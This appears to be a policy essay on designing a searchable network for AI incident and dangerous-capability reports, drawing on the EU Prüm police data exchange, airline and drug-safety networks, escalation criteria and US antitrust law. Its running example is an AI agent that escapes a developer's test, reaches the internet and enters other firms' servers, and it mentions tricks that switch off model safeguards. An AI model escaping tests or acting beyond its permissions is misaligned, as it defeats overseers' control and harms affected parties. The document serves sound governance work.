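Secure hardware could allow a more intelligent comparison. Some processors have a sealed area, often called an enclave, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A and B could check which program was running in the enclave and then send it their full reports in encrypted form. A language model inside could compare the causes of the two incidents and release only a short verdict.

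The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this technology, known as confidential computing, fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, but the ranking does not measure how well it works. The firms would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from several earlier kinds of enclave. An enclave that compared everyone's reports would also be an attractive target. Even with a perfect enclave, there are so few firms that A would still learn that one of four rivals had a match.

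Rate limits are simpler and take fewer resources. With a limit of six searches a day, as between Belgium and Cyprus, A would need 2,000 years to try all 4.38 million combinations.

But rate limits protect the log as a whole much better than they protect its most interesting record. A may want to know only one thing, such as whether B's newest model has ever escaped from a test. If the network allowed searches without a date, A could specify the model and the type of failure and try each of the 12 classes of harm in two days.

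The limits also depend on knowing who is asking. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that SecureDNA's servers couldn't reliably identify the companies that contacted them. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used this weakness to get around the limits without breaking the cryptography. SecureDNA has since fixed it. In an AI network, two firms could also get around the limits by dividing their questions between them and sharing the answers.

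### Dangerous knowledge in questions and answers

Some capability reports would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if no firm minded sharing them. Suppose firm A discovers that its model can help amateurs with a step in weapon-making that experts had thought too difficult for them. Anyone who could read a query naming that step would know which step to ask a model about.

Private set intersection would hide the query from the other firms, but the answer could still reveal something they know. Someone at firm A might submit an untested guess about what a model could do. If it matched another firm's record, they would learn that the idea was worth pursuing.

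The form that developers fill in could also be a risk. It would need a list of capabilities to choose from, and everyone in the network would have a copy. The more precisely the list described dangerous capabilities, the more it would help someone looking for ideas.

SecureDNA partly addresses this by letting scientists add a newly discovered threat to its list without the servers learning what it is. When Sherman and colleagues questioned how well the system protected the list, the SecureDNA team replied that secrecy matters mainly for the few hazards not yet widely known, since most of the others already appear in public documents. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, partly because the list also shows which variants of a known hazard the system would catch.

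The team's argument suggests that AI developers could search fairly openly for well-known capabilities, such as finding flaws in ordinary software, but would need much stricter rules for new ones. Unfortunately, A would most want to ask about new capabilities, because it couldn't find out from published research whether other models had them.

The network could restrict queries to coarse categories, such as "offensive hacking" or "biological threats". This would reveal little but would not be very useful. By late 2026 every leading developer has probably recorded some finding about its models' hacking skills, so a search for "offensive hacking" would match all of them. A government could not tell whether three firms had models that could break into a well-defended network or only models that were good at puzzles.

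Slightly narrower categories, such as "completed a whole attack on a test network without human help", might be a reasonable compromise for hacking. A safe level of detail would be harder to find for biological threats, where a single unexpected step may be the dangerous part.

The alternative is to let a few people with security clearance read the full reports. They could recognise that A and B had described the same capability in different words, and could ask follow-up questions. But a small team would be slower than a computer and would need experts in several fields. It would also concentrate many of the most sensitive reports in one place, or at least knowledge of them among a few people, and developers and governments might resist that for the same reasons they would resist a central database.

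Clearances also don't always carry over between countries. An American official might be allowed to read A's report but not one that B had given to the British government. Even if the official could read both and found that B had solved the problem, the solution might be classified, and A's engineers might not be cleared to hear it.

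## Connections: what a network without a central database still needs from a centre

During the Prüm treaty negotiations, Germany proposed central databases in Luxembourg, but its partners preferred to search one another's records through national contact points, as Santos recounts in *Overview of the implementation of the Prüm Decisions* (2016). Every pair of countries therefore had to build its own connection.

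A network of *n* participants has *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs. Each of the 27 member states needs 26 connections to reach the others, which makes 351 in total because each connection links two states. DNA and fingerprint searches use separate connections, so a complete network for both needs 702.

### How the direct links turned out

Most countries had to pass an evaluation before they could connect. They filled in a questionnaire, did a pilot run with a country already exchanging data, and received a visit from a team of experts. The Council of the EU then had to approve them. After that, they still had to connect to their partners one at a time.

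The deadline for exchanging DNA data was 26 August 2011. Only 12 countries were ready by then, and one of them, Portugal, had not yet exchanged anything. By January 2016, 22 countries were operational, but some barely took part. Belgium had two DNA connections, compared with 21 for the Netherlands.

The Council of the EU keeps a list of which countries are connected to each other, based on what each country reports. On 2 February 2026, 291 of the 351 pairs of countries had a DNA connection listed by both countries in the pair, and 270 had a fingerprint connection listed by both. About a fifth of the network was still missing more than 14 years after the DNA deadline. Sweden was still testing its fingerprint connection with Germany, and France had four such tests on standby.

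The lists don't always match. Italy, for example, reports a DNA connection with Germany, but Germany doesn't report one with Italy. There are 11 such mismatches for DNA and six for fingerprints. They may only reflect late updates, but they suggest that it is hard even to know which links work in a network of direct links.

The delays had several causes. In 2010 Belgium, which then held the Council's presidency, surveyed member states about their problems. The analysis of their answers called legal aspects and government decisions "a constant nuisance" and concluded that technical help alone would not be enough. According to a report from December 2011, eight of the countries not yet exchanging DNA data had technical problems, and Ireland, Italy and Malta still had to set up a national DNA database. Among countries already operational, the most common complaint was a lack of staff, presumably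 because every new partner sent more matches to check.

Members also had to improvise some services that a centre would have provided. Experienced countries formed teams to support and evaluate newcomers. Germany proposed a mobile team of experts and Austria a helpdesk. In 2018 the Council asked the European Commission to consider revising the rules, partly to make it easier for countries to connect.

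### What the router changes

The router replaces this web with what eu-LISA calls a "hub-and-spoke" design. Each country builds one connection, to the router, and can then reach all the others. The 27 member states and Europol need 28 connections in total. The same router will handle DNA, fingerprints and facial images.

The router also ranks the replies from all countries by score, so an Austrian examiner can start with the best matches. This works well only if a score from Spain's software means roughly the same as one from Poland's.

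The router logs queries but does not store the fingerprints. eu-LISA lists "central visibility of query lifecycle" among the router's advantages, which presumably means that its staff can see where a query is stuck. If countries were linked directly, Austria would have to ask Spain to find out.

In August 2026, eu-LISA still gave the second quarter of 2027 as the planned start, but that date could slip. Another eu-LISA system, which registers travellers at the EU's external borders, was supposed to start in 2022 and began operating only in October 2025.

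Even if the router starts on time, it will solve only some of the problems that countries reported in 2010 and 2011. It should greatly reduce the technical work of connecting. But each country will still have to pass its own laws and pay its own examiners, and it may receive many more queries when all the others can reach it at the same time.

### Twenty AI participants

Suppose 20 developers, evaluators and authorities want to search one another's reports. They would need 190 direct links, or 20 links to a router. An organisation that joined later would need 20 more direct links, or one link to the router.

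The saving depends heavily on the size of the network. Six developers could connect directly with 15 links, which is manageable. Connecting 200 participants, including hospitals and banks, would take 19,900 links, and hardly any hospital would maintain 199 connections to search for AI incidents.

Two AI companies could probably set up a secure connection in days, so connecting would be less of a burden for them than it was for the police. It would take longer for each pair to agree on a contract, on the version of the reporting form and on how to check who is asking. A common contract and shared software could solve much of this without a router. Countries already search vehicle records this way, through EUCARIS.

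A router could also help competitors by hiding who is asking. Over a direct link, developer B always knows that a question comes from developer A, but a router could forward the question without A's name and return the answer. Prüm's router doesn't do this. The operator would then have to enforce the limits on how many questions A may ask, since B could no longer count A's questions.

But the operator would learn a lot from the traffic. If A normally sends two queries a week and one night sends 40, something has probably gone wrong at A. Private set intersection would hide what A asked but not the burst of activity. To hide the burst, the network could send queries in batches at fixed times and add dummy queries, but answers would be slower.

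### Networks that kept records at home

Airlines, health insurers and financial investigators have all built networks in which members keep their own records and answer common queries.

| Network | Who runs the centre | What leaves the members' premises | Scale | Later centralised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline safety data (ASIAS) | MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, for the Federal Aviation Administration and the airlines | At first, query results without names; later, de-identified data | More than 40 airlines | Largely, it seems |
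| Sentinel, for the safety of medicines | Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Mostly totals | Records on well over 100 million people | No |
| FIU.net, for suspicious payments | The Dutch justice ministry, then Europol, then the European Commission | Requests, replies and coded lists of names | Financial intelligence units of all EU countries | No |

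The airlines' network is the closest parallel to a network of rival AI developers. Airlines compete, and their safety records include flight data and pilots' reports of their own mistakes. In the mid-2000s NASA and several airlines built distributed archives of these records. Each airline converted its data to a common format and kept it on a server at its own site. Analysts could send the same query to every server and combine the results. One airline might dismiss two terrain warnings on the approach to an airport, but the combined results could show that crews from every airline got the warning at the same spot.

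The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) took over this work in 2007. MITRE now holds much of the airlines' de-identified data. The airlines apparently came to trust it enough to give up some of their original protection. This history is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to share more, because a network without a central database could be a first step, but a cautious developer might see it as a reason not to join.

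Sentinel has kept its records with its members, which are insurers and health systems, some of them competitors. The members convert their data to a common format. If the FDA wants to know whether a drug causes strokes, the operations centre writes a program that counts strokes among people who took it. Each member runs the program on its own computers and can review the results. It sends back mostly totals.

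AI developers could adapt this to records that have no common format. The centre could send every developer the same instructions and have the same language model read each firm's logs on that firm's own computers. The model might look for any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and each firm would send the centre only the number of cases. This would not depend on what each firm's engineers happened to write in a form, and it could find incidents that nobody had noticed. But it would use a lot of computing power, and developers would want to inspect the instructions carefully before letting a program read their logs.

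FIU.net is more like Prüm. Since 2002 it has linked the EU's financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive reports of suspicious transactions from banks. One of its tools turns a unit's list of names into a coded filter, which other units can compare with their own lists. Investigators learn from a match which country to ask.

Its history is a warning to choose an operator with the legal power to run the network. Members had to replace the one they had chosen, even though the records stayed with the national units throughout. Europol took over the technical management in 2016. In December 2019 the EDPS ordered Europol to stop, because the network carried data on people who were not suspects, and Europol's rules did not allow it to process such data. The Commission took over in 2021, and a new EU authority against money laundering is due to follow.

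### Search, counts and alerts

These networks provide different services. A search checks whether a participant has a particular record, a count shows how many participants have seen something, and an alert notifies someone of something they should know. Prüm offers searches, and Sentinel mostly offers counts.

A search can't warn a developer that doesn't know what to ask. Suppose developer A's agent escaped because of a flaw in some widely used test software. A searches the network and finds that developer B's agent escaped in the same way. The two firms compare details and discover the flaw. Developer C uses the same software but has had no escape, so it has no report that could match and no reason to search until its own agent escapes.

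The police rarely have this problem with fingerprints, because they search after a crime, when they already have a print. Even Prüm's automatic DNA comparisons would not help C, since they can only connect two existing records. A standing query would help a little. eu-LISA lists "rematching" among the router's features, which presumably means repeating a comparison when new data arrive. A could then learn about B's incident even if B recorded it months later, but C still could not.

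Counts are useful to governments that want to know whether several firms' models have the same dangerous capability. They are also useful for small problems that matter only in large numbers, such as agents buying things their users never asked for. But a count doesn't show what caused a problem or how to fix it, and with only a few developers it may reveal whose models are involved.

An alert would have reached C in time. To send one, somebody has to decide that the flaw is serious, write a description that C's engineers can use, and know that C should receive it. A router that can't read any reports can't do any of this. If four developers asked about the same failure within a week, an operator who could read the questions might notice and warn the others, but the encryption that protects the questions from competitors would also hide them from the operator.

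One compromise would be for the firms that found a match to issue the alert. After confirming that they shared a failure, A and B could send every member a short, anonymous warning through the router. The logs would stay where they were, and the operator would not need to read them. A and B might prefer to keep quiet, especially if others could easily guess who wrote the warning. GovAI recommends that incident rules also require developers to plan how to fix failures, have someone check that they do, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

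### When an alert should cross borders

Many alerts would interest only a few engineers. Others should reach foreign governments, and someone needs a rule for telling them apart. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a sequence of eight tests:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm has occurred.
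4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The possible outcomes are to escalate the incident for an international response, send an alert that shares information or offers support, or discard the incident. The third test follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

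Gomez and colleagues tried the tests on ten incidents. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI, and classed two as alerts. They discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use ricin. The researchers chose the incidents and applied their own tests, so it is unclear whether officials in different countries would reach the same answers.

The escaped agent from developer A's test might count as a loss of control, which would mean immediate escalation. But Gomez and colleagues gave only an alert to one of their ten cases in which an autonomous agent pursued its own aims. Governments would have to define "loss of control" more precisely before they could rely on the third test. Otherwise, they might receive an urgent message every time an agent escaped from a developer's test.

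The fourth test depends on finding incidents with the same cause, which is what a search network is for. An authority that sees only its own country's reports might discard an incident that looks minor, even if four other countries have had similar ones. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might score two or three out of five for severity. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case only because they assessed the images together.

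Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so neither a search nor this sequence handles them well. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an emergency under the tests, the emergency would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest that firms agree on a normal range and escalate only when the rate, severity or spread of the harm changes abnormally, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. Firms would then have to count the same thing at regular intervals. At present OpenAI measures these signs of mental illness, while Anthropic measures how often conversations could "disempower" a user.

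### The exchange that already exists

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only established exchange of this kind between leading developers. All its member firms signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers spent a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. By May 2026 the six participants were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was taking part.

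Members choose what to tell one another, so the exchange works more like an alert service than a search. They have shared information about security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and have used some of this material to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses (Frontier Model Forum, February 2026). Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

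The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives a good reason for keeping the scope narrow. If the rules are vague, members get many messages that don't matter to them, while an important one may be missed because nobody is responsible for acting on it. The Forum also thinks that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting does. It describes "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but doesn't publish how many reports members have shared or how quickly.

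The summer of 2026 offers an indirect test. Anthropic, Google and Meta had all belonged to the exchange for more than a year, but they identified or disclosed their own break-ins only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have sent no warning through the Forum, or sent one that didn't prompt the others to search their logs. Members may also have discussed the problem privately and kept it confidential. Still, the public announcement seems to have done more than the exchange to start those searches.

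The Forum plans to let other leading AI companies take part on a trial basis and is exploring how to share information with governments. It has not announced a way for members to search one another's records.

### Plans for a new centre

The US government has wanted a broader centre since 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Banking and other industries already have such centres, which mainly pass on warnings about cyberattacks. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan gave the task jointly to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards.

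Progress on a US centre for sharing AI information has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the government's approach also relies on companies to share information voluntarily under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

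*AI Integrity* (2026) has a more detailed proposal for the centre. The centre's members would be five developers (the Forum's members apart from Amazon and Microsoft, plus xAI), four operators of data centres and four national security agencies. Connecting these 13 members through a router would take 13 links, compared with 78 if each member were linked directly to every other. The proposal also calls for legal protection for companies that share information about attacks specific to AI, such as corrupted training data, because existing protection may not cover them. The membership would again exclude Hugging Face, as well as every government except that of the United States.

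On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a wider international pilot to a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. Wong wants to include near misses that businesses and governments encounter when they use AI. He left the technical design open, so the pilot could use a central database, a router or direct links. If all 23 participants joined, linking each pair directly would require 253 links.

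### Who could run an AI router

The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest, because it already has contracts, secure technology and members who are used to sharing. Critics would object that the companies would be running a system that records their own failures. *AI Integrity* faults the existing exchange for its lack of government participation and legal protection. Competition law also limits what an industry body can do.

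Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan another industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its standards would include rules for reporting incidents, so it could settle the common form that a search needs. Stan explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies originally wanted federal oversight but gave up when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. They modelled the body on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, but nobody has yet said how the new body would enforce its rules. Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

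A government agency would have more authority. Three US agencies already accept voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses, and Hoefer expects that a collection of such reports would show which safeguards work and which failures recur. But companies might hesitate to send their questions through a government that could investigate them. A European or Chinese developer would have another reason to refuse an American operator, and American developers would feel the same about a Chinese one. An agency might also turn out to lack the legal power to carry other people's data, a problem Europol had with FIU.net.

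An international secretariat, perhaps one that grew out of Singapore's pilot, would be easier for governments to accept. But companies hold the most useful records, so governments can't offer to share them. The secretariat might work best for passing alerts between authorities, using criteria like those of Gomez and colleagues.

A nonprofit contractor seems the most promising choice to run the searches, as MITRE does for the airlines. It would neither compete with the developers nor regulate them, and members could replace it if it did badly. MITRE itself depends largely on US government contracts, which foreign members might dislike. AI evaluators such as METR understand the subject better, but they need permission from developers to study their models and might be reluctant to upset those developers.

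One organisation doesn't have to provide every service. A contractor could carry encrypted searches that it can't read, while a small team at the Forum or a public agency writes the alerts. If the six Forum members started alone, they could do without a router, since they would need only 15 links. Their first shared expense should probably be the people who write the alerts, because more links would not have helped developer C learn about the flaw in its test software.

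## Access and disclosure: who may ask and what follows a match

A network for searching AI incident and dangerous-capability reports will need rules on who may search and what a participant must disclose after a match. Prüm II has detailed rules on both, written for police forces that want to help one another. AI developers could copy most of the rules on searching, but the disclosure rules are harder to copy because a developer's answer may expose its own mistakes.

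### Who may search under Prüm II

Only public authorities that deal with crime may search, along with any other body that national law gives public powers for that purpose. A burglary victim, an insurer or a private detective can't search Spain's fingerprint records.

Each search needs an individual case behind it, and the searching country has to record its reasons. The European Parliament and Council require this record to show:

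- the purpose of the search, with a reference to the case and, where relevant, the offence
- whether the search concerns a suspect, a convicted person, a victim, a missing person or unidentified remains
- whether the aim is to identify someone or to learn more about a known person

Austria keeps its reasons for a search in its own records, so Spain has to trust that they were good. Austrian officials can later check those reasons against the search logs. The reasons and the logs are kept for three years, or longer if an inspection has already begun. Each country must also make misuse punishable under its own law.

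Searches of faces and police records also require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least a year in the searching country. This threshold is low, and its effect varies by country. Simple theft carries up to five years in Germany but only six months in Austria, so German police could search Spanish records for a shoplifter's face but Austrian police could not. DNA and fingerprint searches have no such threshold.

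Prüm needs its reciprocity rule only for police records, because countries have to make the other kinds of data available anyway. An AI network would probably be voluntary at first, so it would need reciprocity for all the data it shares.

### What has to happen before Spain releases a name

Austrian law governs the search, but Spain responds under its own law. Once an Austrian examiner has confirmed a match, Spain uses Austria's account of the case to judge whether the request is proportionate. If Spanish law requires a court's permission, Spain can take longer than the usual 48 hours to get it.

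The regulation is less clear on whether Spain may refuse. It requires countries to return the data by the deadline, but also makes the return "subject to the decision of a human". The wording is plainer for Europol's requests, where the country decides "whether" to return the data. An official who could only agree would not be deciding anything, so Spain can presumably refuse Austria if the request seems excessive. An AI network should settle this in writing, because rival firms would have many more reasons to refuse.

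Spain also keeps some control over the data after it answers. Austria may use the data only for the purpose for which Spain supplied them, unless Spain agrees to another purpose. Austria must also immediately delete search results that it no longer needs.

### How far the critics got

The EDPS criticised the draft regulation in *Stellungnahme 4/2022* (2022), mainly because it did not make clear which crimes could justify a search or whose data the police could search. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, went further in *Respecting fundamental rights in the cross-border investigation of serious crimes* (2022). The table compares their main demands with the final text.

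| Demand | Made by | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Allow searches only for serious crimes | EDRi; the EDPS for DNA and faces | Partly met: one-year threshold for faces and police records only |
| Leave out facial images | EDRi | Not met |
| Drop mass comparison of unidentified DNA | EDRi | Not met: extended to all DNA profiles |
| Let countries refuse to release personal data | EDRi | Partly met: a person decides, but the right to refuse is unclear |
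| Show that police-record searches are necessary, or add strong safeguards | EDPS | Partly met: voluntary, with the one-year threshold |
| Define whose data the police may search | EDPS | Partly met: defined for faces and police records, but not for DNA and fingerprints |
| Clarify how the rules relate to existing data-protection law | EDPS | Met |
| Leave out driving licences | EDRi | Met |

In *Automated data exchange in Prüm II* (2024), EDRi concluded that legislators had "only minimally heeded" its advice. That seems a little harsh, since the draft would have required countries to hand over core data within 24 hours of a confirmed match, and the final text allows 48 hours and adds a human decision. But EDRi clearly lost the argument over DNA, because the final text dropped the draft's rule limiting mass comparisons to profiles from unidentified people.

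EDRi also found a gap in the checks on facial matches. Police have to review a match only if they want the core data. They can receive a list of similar faces, skip the review and still act on it, perhaps by questioning someone they recognise. A developer could misuse a list of similar incident reports in the same way. Its sales staff might tell customers that a rival's agent had escaped when a computer had only found two reports with similar wording.

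The EDPS also objected that governments had brought the original Prüm treaty into EU law without the usual legislative procedure. Prüm II was therefore arguably the first version to get proper scrutiny. A network based on contracts between AI firms would get even less scrutiny than the original treaty did. Neither the users whose details appear in the reports nor the companies whose servers AI agents had entered would have a say in the rules.

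### Four kinds of AI query

Prüm would exclude AI developers because they are private companies. A network for AI reports would have to admit them, since they hold the best records, but it could give participants different rights.

| Who asks whom | Legal power | Proportionate reason | What the other side could release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to developer | Strong in the EU, patchy in the United States | A particular incident or complaint | The full record, in confidence |
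| Developer to developer | None, only contracts | A recorded incident of its own | The cause and the repair |
| Authority to authority | Depends on each authority's rules for sharing | The same event or model in both places | Report number, date and a contact |
| Evaluator to developer | None, unless an authority appoints the evaluator | A flaw that other models may share | Whether the firm knows of the flaw and has fixed it |

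**Authority to developer.** Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. A developer that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. If a company complained that an AI agent had entered its server, the Commission's AI Office could ask each developer whether its logs for that week contain the server's address. That request would be proportionate, but a demand for the logs of every agent test since January probably would not be.

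An office that can compel a developer to answer has a stronger power than any in Prüm. This power is also more threatening to the developer, because the office can punish it for what the search finds. A network could reduce that threat by separating the staff who run searches from those who investigate violations, and by showing investigators a result only when the harm exceeds an agreed level.

Under California's SB 53, the state receives reports, but officials have no general right to search a developer's logs. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law trusts companies to disclose evidence because they know most about the risks, and that the state then checks their claims. Singer and his co-authors want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

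Developer A has no legal right to an answer from developer B, so the two would need a contract. The contract could require A to have an incident of its own on file before it searches, just as Austria needs a case before it searches. The federal definition of a control incident would be a sensible threshold, because it covers A's escaped agent even if the agent did no damage. California's threshold would be too high, since even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it.

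After a match, B could tell A that a test server had an open route to the internet and explain how B's engineers closed it. A would not need the name of B's model or of the company whose server B's agent had entered.

Questions about misusers need more care because they involve personal data. If A banned someone for trying to build malware, it could ask whether B had banned the same account holder. But shared email addresses and stolen payment details cause false matches, and an innocent person could lose access to several services at once. B should therefore treat a match as a reason to review the account, and decide for itself whether to ban the user.

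Developers should probably not be able to ask each other about capabilities, since even a bare yes reveals so much and governments have a better reason to ask. An authority could collect the answers and tell developers only what they need to protect the public.

Exchange between authorities is the closest to Prüm. If A's agent entered a server in France, the AI Office and California might each have a report on it. They could exchange each report's number, its date and the name of the office in charge, which is roughly what Austria gets when its fingerprint matches an unidentified print from a Spanish crime scene. Either side could then formally request more information.

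The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 has no such provision for foreign authorities, which makes reciprocity difficult, and California might have to answer requests through the federal government.

**Evaluator to developer.** An independent evaluator normally needs a developer's permission for everything. The AI Act makes one exception by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would resemble the non-police bodies that Prüm admits if the law gives them public powers.

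Suppose an evaluator finds a trick that turns off the safeguards of developer A's model. It can try the trick on developer B's public model without asking anyone, but only B can tell it whether an unreleased model has the same flaw. B could reply that it knew of the flaw and had fixed it. The evaluator should have to disclose who is paying for its work. Otherwise, A could hire an evaluator to ask questions that A is not allowed to ask.

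### When a match is an admission

Comparing two failures means reading both reports, so B would have to disclose most of what it wanted to protect before A could confirm a match. To prevent this, A and B could each send their reports to an independent engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement, who would tell both firms only whether the causes matched. B would then decide whether to release a fixed set of details, such as the cause, the repair and a person to call. This would be slower than a Prüm search, and the engineer would gradually learn a lot about every firm's failures. Firms could limit this by rotating engineers or having them return the reports.

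Even a bare confirmation of a match may have consequences. If B had treated its agent's escape as a freak accident, a match with A would show that it could happen again. B would have a stronger reason to stop similar tests, and a court might later ask why it had carried on. B might also have to reconsider whether the law required it to report the escape. The network's rules can't remove these duties, so B's lawyers may prefer that B not search or answer.

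A might also learn from B's details that B's agent had entered a hospital's server and that nobody had told the hospital. Under a strict version of Prüm's limits on use, A couldn't pass this on without B's permission. A better rule would require B to tell anyone its agent had harmed before B received help from the network, and would let A alert an authority if B did not.

The limits on use would also be harder to enforce than they are for the police. The law can punish an Austrian officer who misuses a name obtained from Spain, but B may never be able to prove that A's managers used its failure to time a product launch. A could reduce this risk by letting only its safety staff see the answers, much as companies planning a merger let only a small "clean team" see sensitive data. Several large developers also belong to listed companies, so employees who learned of a rival's unannounced failure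 might have to stop trading its parent company's shares.

B's lawyers would struggle to approve a detailed account within Prüm's 48-hour deadline. But if an agent were still uncontained, 48 hours would be too long, because A would need to speak to someone at B within the hour. A network could set a short deadline for naming a contact and a longer one for the written details.

### Could an exchange among rivals break competition law?

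The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach called the rule of reason.

AI developers have recently had reason to worry about this law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs call the statements an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object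 to a company slowing down on its own.

Amodei had foreseen the problem in the same essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of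 the AI Frontier*.

Most antitrust experts on a panel run by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify rules that hurt competition. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

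The experts were answering a question about slowing down or coordinating releases. An incident search is much easier to defend, because it helps firms improve their products without agreeing to do less. But if a search showed that three firms had models with the same dangerous capability, and all three then delayed their releases, a plaintiff could argue that they had used the search to coordinate. This risk is another reason to leave questions about capabilities to governments.

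An exchange of information can also be illegal by itself. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and sent them reports on one another. The department alleged that the reports helped producers raise prices and reduce output. The case ended in a settlement. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cites the case as evidence that companies need clearer guidance.

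The US antitrust agencies used to have "safety zones" for exchanges of information. They published them in 1993 for health care, but other industries followed them too. For surveys of prices and wages, a third party had to run the exchange, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published figure needed at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25 percent of it.

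An AI network could meet some of these conditions. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could publish a joint count of escaped agents, as long as no firm accounted for more than a quarter of them. But A's search would not meet the conditions, because A wants a recent answer from a single firm. That would not have made the search illegal, since the zones only marked what was clearly safe, and incident reports contain no prices or wages.

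The agencies have since withdrawn the safety zones, along with their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were still working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

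Commentators disagree about how much cooperation this uncertainty prevents. An article in Just Security argues that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security problems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also thinks the fear of scrutiny may deter useful cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's existing exchange supports his view because it runs without a waiver, though its members were slow to agree on the terms.

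A business review letter looks like the most practical solution. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department said it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform whose members shared reports of cyberattacks anonymously. It reasoned that such technical information was unlikely to help members fix prices. Almost the same reasoning could apply to an AI network for sharing reports of security incidents.

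Congress could go further and copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats, an option listed in a Lawfare article. That exemption is part of the 2015 law that is about to lapse, so it isn't a very secure model.

European developers would also need to consider EU competition law, against which a US letter would give no protection. Under EU law, an exchange that reveals a competitor's future plans can be illegal even without proof that prices rose.

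### Trade secrets and official confidentiality

In the EU and the United States, information is a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. B can usually share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing that status. But the more firms receive the information, the harder it becomes to call it a secret.

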